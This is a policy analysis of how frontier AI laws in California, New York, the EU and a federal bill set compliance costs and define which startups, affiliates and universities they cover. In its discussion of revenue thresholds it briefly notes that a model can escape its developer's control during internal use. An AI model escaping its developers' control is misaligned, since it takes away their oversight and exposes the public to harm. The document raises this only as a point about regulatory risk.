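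A critic of regulation also arrived at modest figures. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read a draft of New York's RAISE Act and estimate the hours a frontier company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $300 an hour, first-year compliance would cost about $320,000 to $840,000, less than 1% of the $100 million or more that, by Rinehart's account, a covered model would cost to train.

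Rinehart's method is weak because the language models had no record of what a company had spent. Their estimates also disagreed, which led him to stress how uncertain the cost was. An earlier article on the method, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls existing estimates of AI compliance costs "notoriously unreliable" and tries language models as a possibly more realistic alternative. An estimate in hours also leaves out an outside auditor's fee. New York has since rewritten the law. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million in total, but the amended version uses revenue instead.

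Some larger figures in the debate are not estimates of what it costs developers to comply with frontier AI rules. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the cost of an AI system, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both estimates are for systems built for particular uses, which the Act regulates separately, and not for training a frontier model. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reported that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster adoption of AI.

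All these figures are forecasts. They suggest that publishing a framework and testing a model costs between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars. Outside audits are the largest source of uncertainty. The $2 million in the example above is therefore fairly high for a single model, but plausible for a firm that releases several a year.

### When a duty is worth its cost

A cost can be hard for a firm to bear and still be worth imposing. Let C be the yearly cost of the duties, H the size of the harm they are meant to prevent, and Δp the amount by which they lower its yearly probability. The duties pay for themselves when

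Δp × H > C

If the harm is $1 billion and the duties cost $2 million, Δp must exceed 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. The formula does not include the firm's revenue. If a $10 million firm and a $500 million firm have equally dangerous models, and the duties reduce the danger equally, society gains as much from regulating one as the other.

The answer depends on how dangerous the model was before the duties applied. If its yearly chance of causing the harm was 1%, the duties would have to remove a fifth of the risk to break even. If the chance was 0.1%, they would cost more than they saved even if they removed all of it. Nobody can measure such probabilities well, so the formula is more useful for showing what the two sides must disagree about than for settling the question.

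Size can enter the calculation in another way. The duties might drive a small firm out of business, and the public would then lose whatever it would have contributed, such as cheaper products or a new approach to research. If q is the chance that the duties close the firm and V is the yearly value that others would lose, the condition becomes

Δp × H > C + q × V

Suppose V, the public's loss if the firm closes, is $50 million, and q, the chance that the duties close it, is 10%. The total cost rises from $2 million to $7 million, and the duties must lower the probability of harm by 0.7 percentage points to justify it. For a large company, q is close to zero. Including the risk of closure gives the argument from cost its best form, because it counts a loss to the public instead of treating the firm's difficulty as decisive. The argument still cannot justify an exemption without an estimate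 of the danger.

Small firms also have less to lose if something goes wrong. Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause have too little financial reason to be careful. A startup with $20 million in assets can lose only $20 million in court, even if its model causes $1 billion of damage, while a company worth $100 billion could have to pay the full amount. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the startup less reason to take precautions, which strengthens the case for requiring some precautions by law.

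The cost to small firms is a good reason to look for cheaper ways to protect the public from their models, but it does not by itself show that those models need no safeguards.

### Lighter duties and public help

Regulators can give small firms a lighter set of duties instead of the full set or an exemption. Suppose the full set costs a small firm $2 million a year and lowers the probability of a $1 billion harm by 0.3 percentage points. That reduction is worth $3 million, so the net gain is $1 million. A lighter set that costs $200,000 and lowers the probability by 0.2 points provides a benefit of $2 million, for a net gain of $1.8 million. With these assumed figures, the lighter set is better than either the full set or an exemption. This result is more likely when a few inexpensive precautions provide most of the protection.

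California follows this approach for frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Their model reports, which a developer can usually write in a day, need little more than contact details, a release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions.

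These duties cost little to meet, but the model report contains almost no evidence about danger because only large developers have to include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The lighter tier was partly a concession, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Late amendments that addressed opponents' concerns created the less demanding report and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped outside audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These last two changes mainly helped larger companies.

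The EU still requires small firms to assess risk, but it adjusts the burden of complying. The preamble to its AI Act calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized firms to comply with the rules on general-purpose models, without excessive cost. The Code of Practice, which model developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, repeats this principle in its chapter on safety and security. Small signatories can ask the EU's AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations. Under the Act, reporting commitments in such codes should also reflect the size and capacity of the participants.

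Only some of these rules set lower maximum fines for small firms. For most violations, the AI Act sets a maximum fine as both a percentage of worldwide turnover and a fixed sum. The higher of the two applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. Where the limits are 3% and €15 million, a small firm with €10 million in turnover faces at most €300,000. But as adopted in 2024, the Act's separate article on fines for developers of general-purpose models has no such concession. The same firm could in theory be fined €15 million, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate. For breaches of its transparency and reporting duties, the FRONTIER Act likewise sets one maximum for all tiers, which the Office of Rep. Trahan gives as $1 million per violation per day.

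Governments can also pay some of the cost. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, possibly within the University of California, that would support AI research and safety testing. The project depends on funding from the legislature, and a consortium has until 1 January 2027 to produce a plan. Cheap computing alone would mostly help startups train larger models, which could add to the risk. Public funding for testing is better suited to the problem. On The Future Society's figures, a state that paid for both internal and outside evaluation of a 10^24 model would spend about €460,000, and the developer would pay only for documentation.

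### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Many critics believe that large AI companies support safety rules because the rules will hold back their competitors. A September 2026 essay in the newsletter Amuse on X makes this case against the FRONTIER Act. It describes compliance departments as a fixed cost that a firm with $5 billion in revenue can absorb and a laboratory of twelve engineers cannot. It also warns that only a few organisations may be qualified to assess frontier models, and that a small developer could run out of money if appointments take months. The essay reports that Vice President JD Vance was also uneasy that frontier companies were the ones asking for rules.

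The twelve engineers are a poor example, as the essay partly concedes by noting that the bill has tiers. Their firm would need an outside audit only if it counted as a large frontier developer, which requires spending at least $1 billion on AI. The shortage of assessors is a better objection, because a firm that had just entered that class would compete for auditors with companies many times its size. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to study the market for independent verification organisations every year. But the essay argues that this comes too late, and proposes publishing waiting times and letting developers take valid results from one assessor to another.

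Defenders of the rules reply that the burden is small and falls on companies that can bear it. In its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements of the earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, "not onerous". They would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and the committee said that the risk assessments largely matched what developers already claimed to do. Training costs are a higher barrier to entry than compliance costs. The Future Society estimated the investment behind GPT-4 at about €457 million and the cost of compliance at 0.22% of that, or roughly €1 million.

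The companies' positions do not fit neatly with the claim that incumbents support regulation to protect themselves from competition. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Anthropic praised SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta acknowledged its merits without endorsing it. Several technology trade groups opposed the bill or demanded changes. Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the framework behind it, the rules would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. Such a law would add to Anthropic's costs and leave most startups alone, so it seems poorly suited to holding back new competitors. However, it would also override some state laws, and a company can benefit from that even while accepting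 new federal duties.

Exempting small firms answers much of the objection that safety rules entrench large developers, because exempt startups avoid the compliance costs. The exemption does not help firms that grow past the threshold, or firms whose customers demand the assurances that large developers must provide. For those firms, gradual increases in duties and an adequate supply of auditors matter more than where the threshold lies.

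## What counts as a startup or small developer in law

"Startup" has no settled legal meaning. The word usually describes a young company that aims to grow fast on investors' money, but such a company can be any size. The EU's AI Act mentions startups and treats them as a kind of small or medium-sized enterprise, but never defines them. A legislature that wants to exempt startups therefore has to choose a measurable criterion, and each criterion exempts a different set of AI developers.

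### Ordinary definitions of a small firm

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) decides which firms count as small for federal loans and for contracts reserved for small businesses. It sets a limit for each industry, some in employees and others in average yearly receipts. Its 2023 table put the limit at $47 million in receipts for software publishers and at 1,000 employees for most firms in scientific and engineering research. An AI laboratory could plausibly belong to either industry. A laboratory with 900 employees and $2 billion in average yearly receipts would count as small if it were classified as a research firm, even though its receipts would be more than forty times the limit for software publishers.

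The EU has one definition for all industries, which the European Commission recommended in 2003. A firm is small or medium-sized if

staff < 250 and (turnover ≤ €50 million or balance sheet ≤ €43 million)

The balance sheet total is the value of everything the firm owns, including cash. Because of the "or", a firm has to stay under only one of the two financial limits. A laboratory with 40 employees, no turnover and €2 billion in the bank therefore qualifies, even though its balance sheet total is more than forty times the limit.

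These definitions suit industries in which a firm needs many workers or large sales to operate on a large scale, but frontier AI development mainly requires chips. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a recorded conversation between Appenzeller and Perault, Appenzeller describes startups of seven people, most of them with doctorates in computer science, that spend a good part of their funding on computing. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A seven-person startup could rent that much computing if it had enough money.

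Some legislators have used the ordinary definitions of a small business. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, HB 1709, a Texas bill of early 2025, would have placed duties on companies that used AI unless the Small Business Administration counted them as small. Such an exemption is easier to defend in a law about the use of AI in hiring or lending, where a small firm usually affects fewer people, than in one about catastrophic risk.

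An early version of SB 53 included useful criteria for choosing a better measure. It would have let California's attorney general redefine which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general would have had to consider that developers should ideally be able to tell before training a model whether the law will cover them, that the test should be simple, and that outsiders should be able to check the result.

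### Headcount, valuation and money raised

Headcount is a simple measure. It also gives some indication of how burdensome compliance would be, since a company of seven has nobody to spare for writing a safety framework. But headcount is almost unrelated to how much computing power a developer can buy, and a company can keep it low by using contractors.

A valuation test would cover a laboratory that investors value highly but that has no sales. Appenzeller and Perault suggest one possible model, the $550 billion cutoff in the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a competition bill. Under that bill, a platform's owner could meet the cutoff through either its US sales or its stock-market value. A listed company's market value changes daily, but a private company's valuation changes only when the company sells shares, and it mostly reflects hopes about the future. A fall in the market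 could release a developer from its duties even though its models had not changed.

The amount of money a developer has raised is a firmer figure, though none of the six main regimes uses it. The developer knows the amount before training begins, and it directly affects whether the developer can pay for chips and compliance. Outsiders can often check it, because American companies that sell shares privately usually have to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. But it misses developers funded by their owner or parent company.

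### Training cost when several firms build one model

A test based on training cost assumes that an expensive model must have a large developer. Appenzeller and Perault compare this to construction, where the assumption usually holds because an expensive building has one developer, whose costs are easy to add up. But one company may pay for a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, another for fine-tuning on selected examples, and a third for reinforcement learning.

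In one of their examples, Developer B spends $40 million on the initial training and Developer A spends $10 million on fine-tuning the result. If the law counts only a developer's own spending, a $30 million threshold covers B but not A, even though A's model may be the more capable one. If the law counts everything spent on the model, A's total is $50 million. The law then covers A because of what B spent, and A may not be able to find out how much that was. Dividing B's costs among all the firms that build on its model would be odder still, because A's share would fall whenever another firm downloaded B's model.

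A model's cost can vary enormously depending on what is counted. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models on about a million worked examples of reasoning, which it generated with its own large model. Appenzeller and Perault put the cost of the final training run at under $1,000 and the research behind the examples at probably millions. They estimate that including all of the two companies' related research would bring the total closer to $1 billion. The $1,000 may be a little low. If each example had 5,000 tokens, the standard formula gives about 2 × 10^21 operations, or roughly $3,000 at the chip prices above. Either way, a $100 million threshold would exempt the model if the law counted only the final run, but cover it if the law counted all the related research.

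Even when one company does all the work, the final training run may be a small part of a model's development cost. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of that cost comes earlier, from preparing data, running experiments and failed attempts. On that estimate, if a law counted all these costs toward a $100 million threshold, a developer could reach it with a final run that cost only $10 million.

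A careful definition can solve part of this problem. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate test for companies that fine-tuned a model the bill already covered. Under the final version, such a company would have taken on a developer's duties for the new model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning and spent more than $10 million on them. The test ignored what earlier developers had spent, so there was no need to divide costs between companies. A cheap modification can still make a model more dangerous, but a startup could have worked out whether the duties applied to it.

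SB 53 is less clear about whether a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the compute used to train the original. The bill counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, the required computing power. *More on SB 53*, an article critical of the bill in the newsletter Out of Control, concludes from this definition that the startup does not inherit the original compute. The federal FRONTIER Act has the same counting rule but omits the words about the developer's own use, so a startup that lightly fine-tuned someone else's frontier model would have a weaker argument that this bill did not cover it.

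### The case for revenue

Appenzeller and Perault recommend using revenue because it avoids this problem. Several firms may have built a model, but each firm's accountants already track its own sales. Appenzeller and Perault also argue that a company earns substantial revenue only after its product succeeds in the market, so a revenue test exempts research and applies once people use the product. They add that a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors.

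The point about accounting is sound. The point about affordability is only partly right, because high revenue shows that a company can pay for compliance, but a company with low revenue may be able to pay too. Appenzeller himself says in a16z's conversation that small teams sometimes raise more than $100 million. The argument about the market would be stronger if all the danger came from customers, but a thief can steal a model that its developer has never sold, and a model can escape its developer's control during internal use.

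Out of Control argues that a revenue exemption makes little sense on SB 53's own reasoning, since a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean startup trains it. The article attributes the exemption to the need for political support. It maintains that the law's burdens outweigh its benefits for companies of every size, and it does not call for stricter rules on startups.

Revenue thresholds also vary widely. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold, which they say would cover many startups, and a Texas one with a $100 billion threshold. They think even SB 53's $500 million threshold can be too low. They know of a company with few employees that reached that annual rate of sales after about 15 months, and they object to putting it in the same class as Google and Microsoft. Although such a company is much smaller than Google, it could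 pay for compliance.

A revenue test can also cover companies that hardly work on AI. SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, and Out of Control cites a figure of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them would become a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model. According to the article, nearly all will license a model from someone else, so the practical effect is probably small for now. Counting only revenue from AI would avoid this problem, but a company would then have to decide how much of its income from, say, a search engine with AI-written answers came from the AI.

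### The case for research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on what a company spends on research. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer it as an illustration and note that a legislature could choose a different amount or count only spending on computing.

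They argue that a high enough figure exempts startups without anyone having to define "startup". The frontier companies, of which they count five to ten in the United States, and their budgets also change more slowly than the technology does. Legislators would therefore need to revise the test less often than a compute threshold, and they could understand it without being engineers. Unlike a revenue test, it can also cover a laboratory that sells nothing.

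This approach misses developers who spend less. At the chip prices above, a company could train a model with 10^26 operations every year, spend $900 million on research in total, and stay below the threshold.

Research spending is also harder to check than revenue. A company that buys chips for both experiments and serving customers has to decide how much of their cost is research. Paying staff in shares raises a similar question. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act settles some of this by counting money spent on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, whatever the company's accounting method. Spending more on safety testing therefore moves a developer closer to the threshold, although this would rarely matter at $1 billion. The bill also counts spending on every kind of AI, including a bank's fraud-detection software, whereas Ball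 and Ramakrishnan's clause counts only spending on general-purpose AI.

### How the dollar figures changed

SB 1047 originally used only a compute threshold. Critics objected that as computing became cheaper, the threshold would cover far more than frontier models, so the bill's sponsors added a condition that training also had to cost more than $100 million. This condition would in effect have raised the compute threshold as chip prices fell. At the chip prices above, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, which meets the condition. If prices halved, the same run would cost $70 million and the bill would no longer cover the model.

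SB 53 also began with training compute as its only condition. In July 2025 its author agreed to add a second, annual revenue above $100 million. According to the committee's analysis, the amendment would avoid overburdening smaller startups. The analysis also cites the working group Newsom appointed after his veto, which considered training compute an imperfect test, most useful as an easy first filter.

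The committee credits the $100 million revenue figure to a transparency framework Anthropic published nine days before the hearing. Anthropic had offered it as an example of a threshold, with about $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending as the alternative. The amendment adopted only the revenue threshold. This fits poorly with the working group's report, which had called general developer-level thresholds undesirable because small developers can build powerful and risky models, and gave DeepSeek as an example.

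The September amendments raised the revenue threshold to $500 million in response to opponents. They also applied the basic duties for frontier models to developers below the threshold, who had none of those duties in the July version. A startup with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue therefore gained duties, while a company with $300 million lost most of the duties it would have had. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still complained that the bill should focus on the risk of the model and not the size of the developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

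The same amendments took away the attorney general's power to change the definitions. Instead, California's Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes every year, the first by 1 January 2027. The department may propose criteria based on what models can do, as well as new figures for compute and revenue.

Anthropic's 2026 framework raised its revenue figure to $500 million, five times the 2025 example, and kept the research figure at $1 billion.

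The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending figures cover 36 months, so they look different as yearly averages:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | Yearly average | AI spending over 36 months | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | About $17 million | At least $1 billion | About $333 million |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | About $1.7 billion | At least $10 billion | About $3.3 billion |

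The Office of Rep. Trahan describes these tiers as based on AI spending. This is a fair description of the large tier, because a developer that spends $333 million a year on AI will usually have more than $17 million in revenue. That revenue threshold is about a thirtieth of California's. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $400 million in AI spending every year would be below California's threshold for large developers but above the federal one.

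### What "and" and "or" do

Whether a law joins its thresholds with "or" or "and" can matter as much as the figures. Suppose a law sets two thresholds, $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in research spending. One developer has $800 million in revenue and spends $300 million on research, while another has no revenue and spends $1.5 billion on research. The law covers both developers if it joins the thresholds with "or", but neither if it uses "and".

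For developers hoping to be exempt, the logic is reversed:

not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B)

When a law covers only developers that meet two size conditions, a developer that is small by either measure is exempt. When meeting one condition is enough for coverage, a developer must be small by both measures to be exempt. The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm describes who is exempt rather than who is covered, so the "or" between its two financial limits widens the exemption.

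A legislature has reason to choose "and" if it mainly fears burdening harmless companies, or "or" if it mainly fears missing dangerous ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave both possibilities open. Anthropic's framework uses "or" and the FRONTIER Act uses "and". The amounts have to suit the choice, however. If the FRONTIER Act changed its "and" to "or" without changing the amounts, any frontier developer with $50 million in revenue over three years would count as large, and Congress would probably want to raise that figure.

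At the large tier, the only effect of the bill's revenue condition is to exempt frontier developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in no more than $50 million. The cost of compliance gives little reason to exempt them, since it would be very small relative to a budget of that size. A model that is given away can have millions of users, so a developer with few sales doesn't necessarily have few users or fewer chances to cause harm.

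### The measures tried on hard cases

Private AI companies publish little about their finances, so the figures for the three real companies below come mostly from press reports and date from 2025 or earlier. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 with around 20 employees and no product. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 and released its first product, a fine-tuning service, that October.

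DeepSeek shares an owner, Liang Wenfeng, with the hedge fund High-Flyer, which has paid for its research. DeepSeek said the final training run for V3, its December 2024 model, cost about $5.6 million. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. If both figures are right, DeepSeek looks tiny by training cost but large by total investment.

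The other two cases are invented. The first is a 30-person unit of a bank with 50,000 employees and $20 billion in revenue. The unit spends $150 million on training a model, and the whole bank spends $500 million a year on AI. The second is a non-profit laboratory with 100 employees that receives $600 million a year in donations and spends all of it on AI, including $150 million on training one model. The table ignores the compute threshold and shows only whether each developer would count as large. The $1 billion test for money raised is an illustration, since no law uses one.

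| Developer | At least 250 staff | Revenue over $500 million | Training cost over $100 million | AI research over $1 billion a year | Over $1 billion raised | Large under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, 2025 | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | No | Probably not | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Probably not |
| DeepSeek, early 2025 | Not on its own | Unknown, especially with High-Flyer | No, for V3 | Unknown | No | Unknown |
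| Unit of a bank | Yes, with the bank | Yes, with the bank | Yes | No | No | Yes, with the bank |
| Non-profit laboratory | No | Yes, if donations count | Yes | No | Yes, if donations count | Yes, if donations count |

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case against relying on revenue. It could spend its entire $3 billion on training without becoming a large developer under either SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would cover it only if it spent more than a third of that money in one year. A test based on money raised would cover both Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab but miss DeepSeek, which had no outside investors at the time.

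The bank's unit has the opposite problem. Its parent's lending business makes it large under SB 53, and the bank's spending on fraud detection helps put it over the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. These tests may be reasonable if the aim is to find developers who can afford compliance, but they are harder to justify as a way to find dangerous models.

The non-profit's status depends almost entirely on whether donations count as revenue, and the FRONTIER Act does not define "gross revenues". American non-profits report donations as revenue in their tax filings, so a regulator would probably count them, but a clear definition would be better. The SBA's rules apply only to for-profit businesses, so a law that adopted them could exempt a company with 100 employees while covering a charity of the same size.

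### Affiliates and divided companies

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add a developer's figures, such as revenue, to those of its affiliates. This prevents a company from escaping SB 53's heavier duties by splitting up. If a company with $1.2 billion in revenue divided itself into three companies with $400 million each, their combined revenue would still be $1.2 billion as long as the same owner controlled all three. The rule also applies if the owner puts its researchers in one company and its sales in another, so that the model's developer has no revenue of its own.

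The rule depends on control, so it does not count the revenue of a large investor that has no control. A laboratory could be 30% owned by one of the world's richest companies, get most of its money and chips from that company, and still count only its own revenue. The EU's definition of small firms is stricter. When another business owns between 25% and 50% of a firm, the firm must add the same percentage of that business's staff and turnover to its own. A laboratory with 40 employees that was 30% owned by a company with 100,000 employees would count as having 30,040. The EU makes an exception for venture capital investors, so firms do not usually lose their status by raising ordinary startup funding.

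The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate may have a gap. It covers an entity that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, but in each case only "through an intermediary". Read literally, the definition leaves out a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. A court might well reject a reading that defeats the purpose of the rule, but Congress could remove the doubt by covering both direct and indirect control, as California does.

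Companies might still try to disguise who controls what. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law have long dealt with this:

- Courts can "pierce the corporate veil", which means ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owner when the owner has abused it.
- Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- Labour law can treat several companies as one employer if they share ownership, management and operations.
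- Banking regulators look for common control even when no single owner has a majority of the shares.

They expect such methods to work especially well in frontier AI, where there are so few companies that a sham division would be obvious. This is persuasive for a company that splits itself on paper, but it doesn't address genuine contracts between independent firms. Out of Control warns that large buyers can pass a regulated activity to smaller, exempt firms, and a16z similarly suggests that companies could outsource training to stay below a threshold.

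Suppose a large company pays an independent laboratory $400 million to train a frontier model to its specifications. If the laboratory has no other revenue, it has only California's basic duties. The company may have no duties, since it did not train the model itself. But SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both cover a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, and a regulator could argue that the company did so by placing the order, though neither definition is clear on this point.

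### The delay in last year's figures

A test based on last year's revenue can be badly out of date when a company grows several-fold in a year. Suppose a frontier developer makes its first sale on 1 January 2026 and its sales grow steadily, reaching an annual rate of $500 million after 15 months, as quickly as the company that Appenzeller and Perault mention. It would take in about $200 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so the company would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028. By then its annual sales rate would have been above $500 million for nine months and would have reached $800 million.

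Checking revenue over the previous 12 months at the start of every month would shorten the delay. The same company would then pass $500 million at the end of September 2027, three months sooner. SB 53's delay usefully gives a growing startup time to prepare, but its length depends on the calendar rather than on how much time the startup needs.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's 36-month totals for revenue and AI spending are recalculated on the first day of each month. The company in the example would reach $50 million in revenue after about six months, in mid-2026, and would count as large once it had also spent $1 billion on AI. After the bill had been law for a year, a company that entered the large tier would have 90 days to publish its safety framework. The 36-month window also keeps developers in the large tier after they cut their spending. A developer that spent $100 million a month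 throughout 2026 and then stopped would remain above the spending threshold until April 2029.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause could apply earlier than either, because it also covers a company that plans to spend more than $1 billion in the current year. A laboratory with such a budget would have duties from January, before it had spent the money or sold anything. However, outsiders cannot easily see a private company's budget, and its managers can revise it. A regulator could reduce that problem by requiring frontier developers to report their planned spending each year, even if they expected to stay below the threshold.

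## What counts as an academic developer in law

Size tests work poorly for universities because a large research university has thousands of staff and billions of dollars in revenue, but its AI researchers may share a few dozen chips. New York and the EU have separate clauses for academic research, unlike California and the main federal bill.

### Reasons for treating universities differently

Research is a public good. A company can sell what it learns from a model, while a university usually publishes it and earns little from the people who benefit. Even a modest compliance cost could therefore end a project worth far more to the public than to the university. Governments have good reason to help with that cost, but universities already follow safety rules for radiation, human experiments and dangerous pathogens, even though that research is also a public good.

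Safety research also needs access to models. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outsiders who can only send a model questions will miss problems they could find by examining its weights. Most of this work uses models that someone else has trained, so it does not depend on exempting universities as developers. The California and New York laws help these researchers by not treating a company as "deploying" a model when it gives the model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. The company can therefore share an unreleased model with a university laboratory without first publishing a model report.

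The further argument that a model kept for study reaches few people holds only while its weights stay with the researchers. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Academic researchers also have good reasons to publish their own weights, since others can then check and extend their work.

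Where rules use a compute threshold, an academic exemption affects only universities that have trained a model above it. The remaining argument for an exemption, that universities have too little computing power to train a dangerous model, does not apply to them. Universities with too little computing power already fall below the threshold and need no exemption.

### How much computing power universities have

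Most academic researchers have very little computing power. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three or less out of five, and only about a tenth had access to Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models. The paper also showed that four chips could reproduce Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days. Training that model took about 1.8 × 10^21 operations by the standard formula, less than 1/50,000 of California's threshold.

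The gap between academia and industry has widened. Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry.

Academic facilities vary widely around these averages. Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100s in 2024. The Alps supercomputer in Lugano, which a unit of ETH Zurich runs, has 10,752 chips of a similar generation. The US Department of Energy has announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 newer chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The table shows how long each would take to reach three thresholds if it did nothing else and every chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The 10^23 column uses a former US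 threshold for biological models.

| Facility | Chips | 10^23 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small research group | 4 | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| Princeton cluster | 300 | 10 days | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| Alps | 10,752 | 6.5 hours | 27 days | 9 months |
| Solstice, as planned | 100,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

The figure for Solstice is probably too high, because its chips are faster than the calculation assumes. But no single project is likely to get all of a shared machine for months. An ordinary university laboratory cannot reach 10^26 operations, but a government that wanted an academic frontier model could supply the machine to train one.

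### New York's exemption

The original bill behind New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2025) excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of "large developers" to the extent that they were "engaging in academic research". The bill also provided that if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model to someone else, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the recipient became the large developer and took on its duties.

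The exemption survived the 2026 amendment but the transfer rule did not. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it. Under the new wording, nothing in the article applies to

- accredited colleges and universities in New York State, to the extent that they are engaging in academic research "regarding artificial intelligence models";
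- the Empire AI consortium, a group of New York research institutions that share a computing centre in Buffalo, or its associated institute.

The words "to the extent" make the exemption depend on the activity as well as the institution. A university that trained a frontier model for a research paper would be exempt for that work. If it then sold access to the model, it would no longer be doing only academic research, and the state could argue that the ordinary duties applied to the sale. The law does not define academic research, but the new office that administers the law can write rules that could settle such cases.

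Two of the added phrases narrow the exemption. A university in Massachusetts is not "in New York state", so it could have duties there if people in New York used its frontier model. Columbia or Cornell would be exempt for the same research. Research "regarding" AI models seems to mean research about the models themselves, so a chemist who trained a very large model to design catalysts might not qualify.

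State universities may fall outside the act for a separate reason. The act applies to a "person" who trains a frontier model, and its definition of a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The State University of New York is a public body, so the act may not cover it even when it is not doing research.

Dropping the transfer rule left a gap. Suppose Columbia trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations as exempt research and then sold it outright to a company with $600 million in revenue. Under the original rule, the company would have taken on the duties of a large developer. The amended law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The company did neither, so it may have no duties unless it modifies the model heavily. The old rule also had a weakness, because it applied only to a company that received full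 rights to the model. Universities that license their inventions normally keep the right to use them for research and teaching, so the rule would not have covered a company with an exclusive licence of that kind.

### The EU's exclusion of scientific research

The EU's AI Act bases its research exemptions on a model's purpose and has no exemption for universities as such. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Companies such as pharmaceutical firms can also rely on these provisions, which do not cover a general chatbot that a university offers to the public.

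Article 2(6) is strict because research must be the model's "sole" purpose. If a university trains a model to study how language models learn but also lets local firms use it for translation, the model has two purposes and the exclusion probably doesn't apply. Article 2(8) is broader but temporary, since it covers research on a commercial model only until release. It is also hard to reconcile with the Act's rules on systemic risk, which require a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10^25 operations, possibly long before any release.

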